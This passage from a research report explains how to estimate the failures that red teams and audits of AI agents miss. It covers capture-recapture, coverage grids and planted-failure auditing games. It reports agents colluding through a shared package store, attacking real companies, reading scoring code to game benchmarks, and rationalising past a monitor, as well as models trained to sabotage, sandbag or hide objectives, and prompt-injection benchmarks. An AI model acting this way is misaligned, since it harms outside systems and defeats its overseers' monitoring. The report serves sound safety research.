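Researchers have begun applying capture–recapture to work done by language models. *VSAT*, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that Theodoro cites, estimates how complete a model's security audit of a web application is. The audit examines the application through several "lenses", and each lens counts as a capture. Lenses are cheaper than separate teams, but if one model applies them all, they may miss the same problems. Another project Theodoro cites used the method to count labeling errors found by several model judges.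 Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (October 2026), Tal, Liu and colleagues tested security tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Because the total is known, we can check the formula against this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 found 85 of the vulnerabilities. The table pairs it with three other tools and applies Lincoln–Petersen to each pair.

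| Claude Opus 5 paired with | Found by the other tool | Found by both | Found in total | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, same review command | 73 | 71 | 87 | 87 | 108 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 31 | 89 | 96 | 108 |
| Snyk Code | 89 | 73 | 101 | 104 | 108 |

The two Claude models found nearly the same vulnerabilities, so the formula suggests they found everything, but they missed 21. Both ran under a built-in review prompt that excludes one class of vulnerability and restricts the reporting of two others. Neither reported any vulnerabilities in the excluded class. When Tal and colleagues replaced the prompt, Opus 5 found 16 of the 20 vulnerabilities in those three classes, up from nine. Two red teams with the same instructions could miss the same kinds of failure even if they never spoke to each other.

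Snyk Code, a static analyzer that checks code by fixed rules without running it, missed different vulnerabilities from Opus 5. Their overlap gave the best of the three estimates, but it was still too low, implying fewer than three missing vulnerabilities when there were seven. The pair that included Codex Security gave an intermediate estimate, but Codex often got no credit because it pointed to a line just above the vulnerable one. Some of its misses were therefore vulnerabilities it had noticed but reported on the wrong line.

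The true total in this test is not completely certain either, because the AI tools reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that were missing from the list of 108. Snyk employees built the benchmark and the company sells Snyk Code, so these results are better evidence about overlap than about which tool is best.

### Running the same tool again

Repeating a scan costs much less than hiring a second team. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, measured how much the results change from one scan to the next. They ran five Claude configurations on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each with the same prompt. They used the 44 findings that Snyk Code reported on the same applications as a reference.

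| | In the reference set | Not in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings across all configurations | 158 | 161 |
| Appeared in only one of five runs | Not reported | 80 |
| Appeared in all five runs | 134 | 22 |

Someone who ran one scan would have missed many of the reports in the right-hand column. Repeating the scan shows how much of a tool's output depends on chance and how much more it might report if it kept running. Another 24 unmatched findings appeared in exactly two runs. Applying Chao's formula to these counts gives an estimate of at least 100 further unmatched reports.

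The more consistent a tool is across repeated runs, the more complete its search appears, even if it misses the same failures every time. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort found the same 25 of the 44 reference findings in every run. If we treated any two of its runs as separate teams, the estimated total would be 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, which suggests a complete search even though 19 findings were missing.

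Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four older models 100 times against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Two of the models tried a password they had found in one service on another service, in 57% and 49% of their runs, while the other two never did. A team that used only one of the latter two could have repeated its test 100 times without learning that this attack was possible. The models also kept different amounts of conversation history, so the difference may have come from the setup rather than the models.

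### Findings that may be false alarms

An unmatched finding in the repeated scans is one that Snyk Code did not report, so it may be either a false alarm or a real vulnerability that Snyk Code missed. In one application, the models reported in all 25 runs that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another application, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw, which was probably real. Models can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct finding, and a finding that appears once may be a rare discovery or a one-off error, so someone has to check each unmatched finding against the code.

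Some of the 80 one-off findings may be duplicates. The researchers treated two reports as the same finding only if they gave the same type, file and line, and Snyk (2026) cautioned that other matching rules would change the percentages. A tool that reports one flaw on slightly different lines in different runs would appear to have made several one-off findings.

False alarms usually make the Lincoln–Petersen estimate too high because they lengthen one team's list without adding to the overlap. Misread DNA has the same effect when ecologists count animals. Suppose three of the nine types that only team A found were false. Team A would then have 15 real types, and the estimate would fall from 30 to 25.

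If both teams rely on the same judge model, they may also share its false alarms. Suppose instead that three of the nine shared types are false. Removing them leaves team A with 15 types and team B with 12, with six in common, so the estimated total stays at 30. But the teams would have found only 21 real types, so the estimated number missing would rise from six to nine.

### Adding a different kind of record

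With two teams, there are only three counts: the failure types found by team A alone, by team B alone and by both. The estimate uses all three, so no data is left to check whether the teams were independent. A third team raises the number of counts to seven. Statisticians can then fit log-linear models, which calculate the expected number of types for each combination of teams and can include extra overlap between particular pairs. These models still need an assumption about the types that no team found, and the data can't test it.

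Theodoro's November 2026 study shows how much the choice of lists matters. It estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from their logs. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run, while a separate ledger kept the true count. Two ordinary logs recorded the actions, one where the calls originated and one where they arrived. In the main experiment, Theodoro shut down the relays for both logs at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds, so the logs lost many of the same actions.

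The third record was the state of the system at the end of the run, including any messages it had sent. This record missed about 40% of the actions, because later actions had overwritten or undone them. But it didn't depend on the relays, so the outage did not affect it.

| Lists compared | Runs in which the 95% interval held the true count |
|---|---|
| The two ordinary logs | 10 of 277 |
| Both logs combined, compared with the end state | 269 of 277 |

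The two ordinary logs together missed an average of 56 actions per run, and their overlap accounted for fewer than two of them. The logs matched closely for the periods when the relays were working, which gave almost no information about the outage. With the end state included, the typical error was about four actions. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of technical problems, mostly with the laptop that ran them. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.

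The end state was less complete than either log, but its gaps had a different cause. It showed 59.6% of the actions lost from both logs and 60.4% of the others. An action was therefore about equally likely to appear in the end state whether or not the outage had removed it from the logs, and the formula requires this independence.

In Theodoro's simulations, the estimate could also fail without warning. When the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that weren't visible in the end state, the interval contained the true count in only about 19% of cases, yet it was barely wider than before. In one environment, matching records by an action's effect instead of an exact identifier cut the success rate from 95% to 40%. A team has to look for such problems in the design of its search, because they won't be visible in the estimate.

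The study used a single experimental setup and counted hundreds of actions that software could match precisely. A red team has a few dozen failure types sorted by people, and these vary much more in how hard they are to find. The study is good evidence that searches should differ in the kinds of things they miss, but it doesn't show that a red team's interval would be right 97% of the time.

### Choosing teams that miss different things

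Teams A and B both test the customer-service agent by talking to it. The manager could add a third search that examines the payment, mail and account records for actions that customers did not request or never heard about. If the earlier estimate of 30 failure types is right, the 24 that teams A and B have found are 80% of the total, so about 80% of the types in the new search should already be on their combined list. Suppose the new search finds 12 types and only six are on that list. The new estimate of the total is then 24 × 12 / 6 = 48. The teams would now know of 30 types, the earlier estimate of the total, and would have reason to think that 18 more were missing.

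The new search should still be able to find most of the failure types that the other teams can find. If it could detect only payment errors and the other teams could detect only rude replies, their findings would not overlap, however thoroughly they searched. The manager should compare the searches only on failures that both could have found.

Using a model from another company is an easier way to vary the search. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analyzed 18 sets of code reviews from one software team. Models from five companies found 154 confirmed defects, including 87 that only one model found. On average, models from one company found 34% of the defects, models from two found 57%, and models from three found 75%. All five together found 100%, but only because the list couldn't include defects that every model missed.

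The US Census Bureau has used an independent survey after each census since 1980 to estimate how many people the census missed (Mule, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Capture/recapture Estimation Using Census and Administrative Data*). Two red teams can similarly work independently by using different models and instructions and keeping their findings separate until both have finished. They can then sort all the findings with one codebook.

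Teams that search the same parts of the agent will repeat some of each other's work. Giving each team different parts would probably reveal more failures for the same money, but it would leave too little overlap to estimate what the teams missed. A manager could compromise by having both teams search one part, such as refunds, and dividing the rest between them. The resulting estimate would apply only to the shared part.

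## Which failure types can a red team miss however long it runs?

The singletons in the log and the overlap between the teams' lists give information only about failures the teams could have found. Suppose the customer-service agent pays a refund twice when two copies work through the same queue of claims. Teams A and B each test a single copy by chatting with it, so neither can find this failure, however long it tests.

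A red team's search frame is everything that its chosen people, tools, prompts and environments could reach if the search ran indefinitely. The team will miss any failure type outside that frame, just as pollsters who take names from a telephone directory will never reach people without telephones, however many calls they make. A discovery curve can flatten because the team has nearly exhausted its frame, even if many failure types lie outside it.

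### When a search is certain to find everything

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, published in October, proved that testing and repair will eventually deal with every attack on a system under certain conditions. The number of possible attacks, N, must be finite. In every round of testing, each attack that still works must have at least some fixed chance ε of discovery, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Developers must also repair each discovered attack by the next round, and later updates must not undo the repair. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

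N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

This shrinks toward zero as testing continues. The proof also works for families of attacks that a single repair can stop, which closely resemble failure types grouped by fix.

Suppose the customer-service agent has 34 failure types, as Chao1 estimated, and each round produces one finding. If every type always has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the next finding, about 6,500 findings give at least a 95% chance of having seen all 34. The double refund doesn't meet that condition, because its chance of discovery is zero in every round. The teams would still be missing it after 6.5 million findings, years after their curve went flat.

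A team can also miss a failure because it rarely uses the method that would reveal it. Majumdar and Chavan show that discovery remains certain even if an attack's chance per round keeps shrinking, as long as the chances over all rounds add up to infinity. Suppose instead that a team runs ten sessions in Spanish in the first month, five in the second, and on average keeps halving the number. It will run only about 20 Spanish sessions in all. If a failure occurs in one Spanish session out of 100 and never in English, the team has about an 18% chance of ever finding it.

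The guarantee is weaker for an agent that keeps gaining tools or accepting longer conversations, since each change can make new attacks possible. If the number of attacks grows without limit, testers may eventually find any particular attack but always have others left to find.

### Following up a success

Even within the frame, red teams follow up their successes, so their findings are not the independent draws that the estimators assume. Suppose the teams had followed up each of the nine singletons with one successful variation. The log would then contain 129 findings of the same 24 types, with no singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass and the Chao1 estimate of the number of missing types would both be zero, although the nine extra sessions had provided no information about unseen types.

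Adaptive search also changes which failures are easy to reach. Suppose a tester discovers that the agent accepts made-up manager codes. Before that discovery, each session might have had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a refund above the agent's limit. Once the tester can build on the codes, the chance might be one in 20.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes an error called adaptive bias in estimates of residual risk, the chance that a fuzzer that has found no bug would find one if it ran a little longer. The error arises because estimators designed for purely random inputs treat the chance of reaching a particular bug as constant. With a greybox fuzzer such as AFL, the one in Böhme's earlier tests, that chance rises over time because the fuzzer builds on inputs that reach new code.

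Böhme and colleagues found that those estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk was that low. They developed new estimators that allow for the bias. Estimates for a red team should also be too low when testers build on their successes, though the error may be larger or smaller than a fuzzer's.

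A team can keep following its hunches and still get a usable estimate of the missing mass if it sets aside some sessions for scenarios picked at random from its whole list, regardless of earlier findings, and calculates the estimate from those sessions alone. The estimate would still cover only the search frame.

### How instructions and scenarios narrow the search

The instructions set much of the frame. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works, 38 on red teaming by people and 190 on automated methods. They found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some instructions were only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

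To test how much the wording of the instructions matters, they took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making a particular poison. One attacker model wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions and tried them on five openly available models. After excluding failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results.

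| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, at the middle level, in detail | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Averaging across kinds of harm hides opposite trends. For harm to people's autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest wording to 15.3% with the most detailed. For psychological harm, the most detailed wording worked best, at 22.7%. A typical change in the kind of harm requested in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the 1.31 for a change of target model.

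The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker because they were part of the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded and didn't count failure types. Showing testers an attack that works might raise their success rate while leading them all to find the same failure. But whatever the exact rates, an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover, as Feffer and colleagues point out.

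Behavioral audits also depend on how their seeds are worded. Anthropic advises seed writers to imagine even behavior that may matter only in more capable models, then to drop drafts that seem redundant or unlikely to produce an informative result. Dropping drafts saves money, but together with the trial runs on existing models, it favors failures that someone has imagined and that those models already show.

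Evaluation awareness can hide a failure even when the scenario is well chosen. If the model recognizes the test and behaves well, the auditor could repeat the scenario indefinitely without seeing what the model would do in real use. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, it worked from cases in which the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Designers also can't remove every clue. A scenario that tests whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, which may itself look suspicious.

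### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known software weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

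Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that each involved a single agent. They occurred during exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.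 An unreleased research model broke into a third organization, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) asked in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* whether existing tests could have predicted the OpenAI incident, which they divided into four behaviors based on OpenAI's account. They write that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviors and that safety researchers had not singled them out as especially worrying. Tests usually check one agent's run for one kind of misbehavior, but this incident combined several kinds over thousands of runs, and some of them looked minor on their own.

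People had considered the general risk. Six months earlier, Anthropic had added 70 scenarios to Petri, some about collusion between agents. But "collusion" can cover many different situations, and a team can learn little from a scenario in which two agents agree to deceive a user about what a thousand agents with broken tasks will do.

### How much effort the missed behaviors took to find

Slocum and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version of each step and ran publicly available models through it, 64 times per step. They used one real agent and simulated the others.

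| Behavior | What happened in the reproduction |
|---|---|
| Writing files to shared infrastructure without permission | Common. One model, GLM 5.2, tried to misuse the package store in all 64 runs and left files there in seven |
| Asking other agents for help | Rare in all the models tested |
| Sharing ways to break in | Varied widely. GLM 5.2 considered the other agents in 2% of runs, the newer GLM 5.3 in 92% |
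| Using shared methods to reach outside systems | Very common |

Requests for help became much more common when the researchers added one sentence telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. A team that tested without that sentence could easily have concluded that the behavior is rare. In some runs, the models also broke into the testing service, read the scoring code and inferred that asking for help would raise their score. The researchers excluded those runs.

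An automated auditor built on Petri could also elicit all four behaviors, given only a general description of each. The cost varied greatly between behaviors, and the request for help accounted for most of the total. If an audit elicits a behavior once in 100 attempts, a team needs about 160 independent attempts for an 80% chance of seeing it. If the rate is once in 10,000, the team needs about 16,000 attempts. A team can therefore miss a behavior within its search frame because its budget doesn't allow enough attempts.

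The researchers then had another model read each batch of audits and suggest ideas for the next. This cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of provoking the request for help by a factor of 2.2, but the findings from this adaptive search could not go into a Good–Turing estimate.

These results show that automated audits can find such behavior once someone has described it. Slocum and colleagues say they succeeded by hand only because they knew what to look for, and that they did not try to solve the problem of anticipating which behaviors matter.

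### What Anthropic's audits had left out

In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind and identified two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs from its incident one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%.

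Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the permitted systems. It is now adapting its evaluations to include impossible tasks, multiple agents and runs of thousands of turns.

Run length matters because some of these failures appeared late or developed gradually. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to the real company, while a conversation in the public version of Petri lasts up to 30 turns. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of samples that its actions might affect real systems. It almost never acknowledged this by the time it succeeded, more than 1,000 actions later. Questioning the model only near the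 start would have given a much more reassuring picture of its reasoning.

Mythos 5 failed often in the missing situation. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke the behavior. The models also took these actions only when they believed at least part of the situation was fake, which in the simulation was true. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a failure look more common than it is, as well as hide it.

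In a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated platform, although a variant trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. A model had to carry out the whole chain of steps and was told that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested the steps separately. A team that relied only on the production models' result in this simulation would not have learned how readily some other models took individual steps.

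A red team can also miss failures that its judge or monitor doesn't recognize. Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning until the incidents. When it later ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

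Anthropic also searched about 481 million older transcripts from training, testing and other work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. This method could find only failures that left signs of internet access, however many transcripts it covered.

Whether the incidents count as missed failure types depends on the codebook. Anthropic considers them more severe cases of known problems, since earlier system cards had already described reckless actions and rationalization. OpenAI includes reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, among its lessons for alignment, and that was also a well-known problem. A team with a broad type called "reckless action" would have added nothing to its discovery curve in July, but if it had separated reckless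 acts inside a test from attacks on outside companies, it would have added a type and had a better record of what the model could do.

### Checking the search against a list

One remedy is to compare the search with a list of known risks. Grid coverage is the share of cells in that list that a team has tested. A team estimates sample coverage from its own findings, whereas grid coverage can reveal a listed risk that the team has missed even when nothing in those findings suggests it.

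In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues built a grid of this kind at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They used a model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types, including 106 that they added from other literature and their own reasoning. The grid has four rows for the attacker's goal, such as stealing information or disrupting the service, and six columns for the technique, such as persuasion or hiding instructions in a document.

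They then placed three major benchmarks in the grid. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, covers four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents that read data containing hidden instructions, and both cover the same two cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. The row for service disruption stayed empty even after three more benchmarks were added, although researchers have published attacks that make a model produce 46 times as much text as it should.

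The 25% figure weights all cells equally, but the same six cells hold 409 of the 507 attack types, or 81%. A benchmark can also cover a cell without testing most of the types in it. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, while the four cells it covers contain 364 types. A team can therefore report low or high grid coverage from the same tests, depending on what it counts.

The grid also depends on how people sort the attacks. When a second model reclassified 200 attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. One of the six covered cells, stealing information through hidden instructions, contains none of the taxonomy's attack types, although two of the benchmarks test for this.

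Any such list will also go out of date. Iyer and colleagues found that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks extended the taxonomy, a share that had been fairly steady since 2024. The discovery curve for the whole field was still rising after 932 papers. The grid also would not have helped with the July incidents, because it classifies what an attacker does to a model and those incidents involved no attacker. A team could have tested all 24 cells without giving an agent an impossible task.

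Software engineers have studied a similar measure, code coverage, which is the share of a program that the tests run. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large programs and planted small faults in the code. Larger sets tend to cover more code and catch more faults, but among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. They recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, not as a target.

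Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found a closer relationship between coverage and bug finding in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, and fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs. But the fuzzer best at covering code was not necessarily the best at finding bugs. For a red team, an empty cell is a good reason to test something new, but a full grid is weak evidence that few failures remain. Code coverage is measured against a fixed total, the program's existing code, whereas a list of risks contains only those its writers knew about.

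### Searching for variety

Another remedy is to reward an automated attacker for finding something different, because one rewarded only for success tends to keep using what works. *AutoPI* (2026) compares several systems that attack agents by hiding instructions in the data those agents read. PIMiner used the same technique in 93% of its successes. AutoDojo succeeded at least once with 21 of 34 techniques, but five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of its successes. The paper's own system, also called AutoPI, steers the attacker through a taxonomy of techniques. It covered more of them than any other system, although one other system succeeded more often.

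A system that succeeds more often has more chances to show variety, so the researchers also compared the systems at an equal number of successes. Red teams need the same precaution, because a longer log contains more types even if the search is no better.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured what happens without incentives for variety. Their system generates prompts, keeps and varies the promising ones, and looks for failures in six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. One rule requires prompts to differ enough from one another, and a coverage rule requires failures from most categories. The main tests used one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and a limit of 1,000 prompts.

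| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories with a failure | Novel failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No rule on differences between prompts | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No rule on coverage | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| Both rules, no limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 |

Without the coverage rule, the system found almost as many failures but missed four categories entirely, which someone looking only at the total would hardly have noticed. Removing the limit on prompts added just five failures and took about 4,700 prompts, judging by the reported efficiency. For this system, the rules about where to look widened the range of failures found more than searching several times as much did. The results come mainly from one fairly small model, so the benefit could be quite different for other models.

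Making attacks more varied does not necessarily let a red team find failures that its setup excludes. Majumdar and Chavan note that a more diverse search, even one that rewards an attacker for curiosity, does not show that every remaining attack still has a chance of being found. Both *AutoPI* and Wei and colleagues define variety partly by categories that people chose in advance. Wei and colleagues' system also sends prompts to only one model at a time. It could find hundreds of different prompts that cause failures in each of the six categories, but it would never discover the double refund, which requires running two copies of the agent at once.

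## Can planted failures show how much a red team misses?

A manager can test a search directly by hiding some failures in the agent and counting how many the teams find. Software engineers call this error seeding. Someone outside the test team adds known faults to a program, and the testers search as usual without knowing what those faults are. The share of planted faults they find is an estimate of the share of natural faults they find.

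Suppose an engineer had planted ten failure types in the customer-service agent before teams A and B started work. One makes the agent skip the identity check when a customer mentions a bereavement. Another makes it refund the shipping fee twice on orders sent in two parcels. The teams find seven of the ten, along with the 24 natural types in the log. If they found natural types at the same rate, those 24 are 70% of the total:

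N ≈ n × S / s = 24 × 10 / 7 ≈ 34

Here N is the total number of natural types, n is the number of those found, S is the number of types planted and s is the number of those found. About ten natural types would still be missing.

The arithmetic is the same as in capture–recapture, except that the list of planted failures replaces a second team's list. But the engineer chooses what to plant, so she can include failures that may lie outside the teams' search frame, such as the double refund that needs two copies of the agent.

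The engineer has to leave the planted failures out of the count of 24 and remove them before release. A planted failure can also mask a natural one. If the agent already skips the identity check, testers can't find out whether it would have accepted a false identity. Researchers who plant behaviors in language models often avoid this masking by putting each behavior in a separate copy of the model.

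### What ten plants can show

With only ten planted failures, the estimated detection rate depends heavily on luck. The ranges below show the detection rates consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Plants found, out of 10 | Detection rate | Estimated natural types | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% to 88% | 40 | 27 to 91 |
| 7 | 35% to 93% | 34 | 26 to 69 |
| 8 | 44% to 97% | 30 | 25 to 54 |
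| 10 | 69% to 100% | 24 | 24 to 35 |

The range for seven plants happens to match the interval from Chao's method for the same log. The range should be somewhat wider, because it doesn't account for chance in which natural types the teams found.

Even finding all ten plants is limited evidence, because a team that finds only 74% of failure types would do so about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of types like the planted ones, a team would have to find all of 29 plants. Finding 70 out of 100 plants would narrow the range to between 30 and 40 natural types, but designing 100 convincing failures is a large project.

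### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group, which isn't told what the flaw is, investigates. In a well-known game in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which developers often use to grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One of the researchers told VentureBeat that building the model was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project". Four teams investigated it, three of them with access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and samples of its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

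People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic built AI agents that could play it repeatedly from the same starting point. A single agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and examine the model's internal workings found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

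Another agent ran hundreds of conversations looking for any concerning behavior, much as a behavioral audit does. It found seven of ten implanted behaviors, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent's task was easier because researchers told it which behavior to test for. In 88% of runs, it built a test that distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

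The agent found seven of ten odd behaviors, all of which came from instructions in the models' system prompts rather than from training, according to a risk assessment that Anthropic published in April 2026. One of the three it missed was a form of sandbagging (deliberately doing a task badly) that could be mistaken for an ordinary lack of ability.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a procedure closer to Anthropic's real audits. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenario descriptions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge the models and identified all five correctly.

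The automated auditor's own report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehavior, hid the evidence. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A detection rate therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the person who reads the results, so a team that tests only its auditor may get the wrong figure.

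The harmless models are useful because an auditor who calls every model a saboteur would also find all three saboteurs. But the sample is very small, and an audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide, and they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

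In Anthropic's next published exercise, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code, but only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce. The audit did not detect the behavior, although the company's audits had detected misaligned models in all earlier exercises. Anthropic considers those conditions plausible in real use, though they did not occur in its own internal use at the time. Its separate monitoring of models in use did detect the behavior.

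### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench allows much more systematic comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by training each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in four ways. The behaviors include flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The four ways combine two choices. The researchers instilled a behavior by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behavior, using either examples of good denials alone or a stronger method that also penalized earlier admissions.

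The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then guessed the hidden behavior up to ten times. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set, for a total of about 11,600 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful added tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. When a helper model wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, success rose to 58.0%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, success stayed at about 35%, partly because the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered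 success to 22.3%. Models altered this way often confessed to misbehavior they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

Success rates varied widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 60 of 64 runs on models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, but in only 17 of 64 on models that agree with users who are wrong. When the agent was given summaries of transcripts from Petri, the open-source auditing tool, these figures changed to 37 and 41. With the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and Petri's standard scenarios mostly concerned sabotage. Two methods with similar overall rates can therefore miss different failures.

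One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through chat alone, since nothing prompted the agent to mention Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool and a helper model, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions trained less strongly against admitting to it, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

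The agent could also see a failure and misidentify it. Petri's summaries of one model described the planted behavior, which was growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A red team that made the same mistake would file the finding under an existing type and never count the new one.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later improved on the chat-only result. They trained many copies of a model to have known behaviors, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy report its own. With the add-on, an agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool as they measured it. But 59% is only about one point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for text completion. The add-on also has a high false-positive rate, so a model with no planted behavior may report one from the add-on's training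 examples.

On a replica of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviors but never the objective behind them. Counting the planted failures found gives each one equal weight, even if the one still missing explains all the others.

### Are planted failures like natural ones?

The seeding formula works only if a red team finds planted and natural types at the same average rate. If the natural types were half as easy to find as the ten plants, the 24 natural types in the log would imply about 69 in total instead of 34. Even 1,000 plants would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of the rate for planted types more precise.

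AuditBench shows how much success rates can depend on the method of planting. All four versions of a behavior have the same short description, and the agents had the same budget for each. The table applies some of the measured success rates to the invented log, as if the teams had found natural failure types at those rates.

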